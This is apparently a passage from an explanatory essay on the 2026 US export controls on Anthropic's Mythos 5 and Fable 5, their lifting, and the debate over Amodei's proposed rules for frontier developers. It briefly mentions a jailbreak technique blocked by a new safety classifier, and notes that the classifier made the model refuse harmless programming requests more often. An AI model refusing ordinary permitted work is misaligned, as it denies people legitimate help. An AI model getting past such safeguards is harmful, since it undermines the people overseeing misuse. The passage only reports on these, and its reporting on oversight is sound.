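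By then the dispute was over. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July. Customers regained Fable 5 on 1 July. The controls ended 18 days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

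The controls ended after Anthropic agreed to measures against misuse of Fable 5, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also made the model refuse harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.

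That last promise comes closest to what was missing in April, because officials would hear about some problems without waiting for a reporter to find them. But it is voluntary, and it is unclear whether an outsider building websites would count as a "misuse pattern". Anthropic argued that such rules should become binding and apply to every leading developer.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the June order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order showed that the government could take a leading model offline within hours without any new law, but Washington had no published standard for when to do so.

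### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such rules for the leading developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted compulsory risk assessments and outside tests, with evaluators stationed inside the companies. The government would be able to stop training runs it considered too risky. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei did not want a general pause.

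The plan is mainly about how fast developers build stronger models, so it would have done little about the April breach. The one part that might have helped is stationing evaluators inside a developer's offices, where they would work on the developer's own computers and not need access through a vendor environment. This could close the route the group reportedly used, but it would also give more outsiders access to sensitive systems.

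Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). His suspicion is reasonable, since a company as large as Anthropic can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small rival. Lawmakers can reduce that advantage by exempting smaller firms, as California did when it reserved its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The proposed wait is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would slow the companies with the strongest models and give their competitors time to catch up.

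Amodei's motives matter less for a narrower rule requiring developers to check whether a contractor's account has permission to use a particular model. This is routine security work that a small developer can afford, so the rule would give Anthropic little advantage over its rivals.
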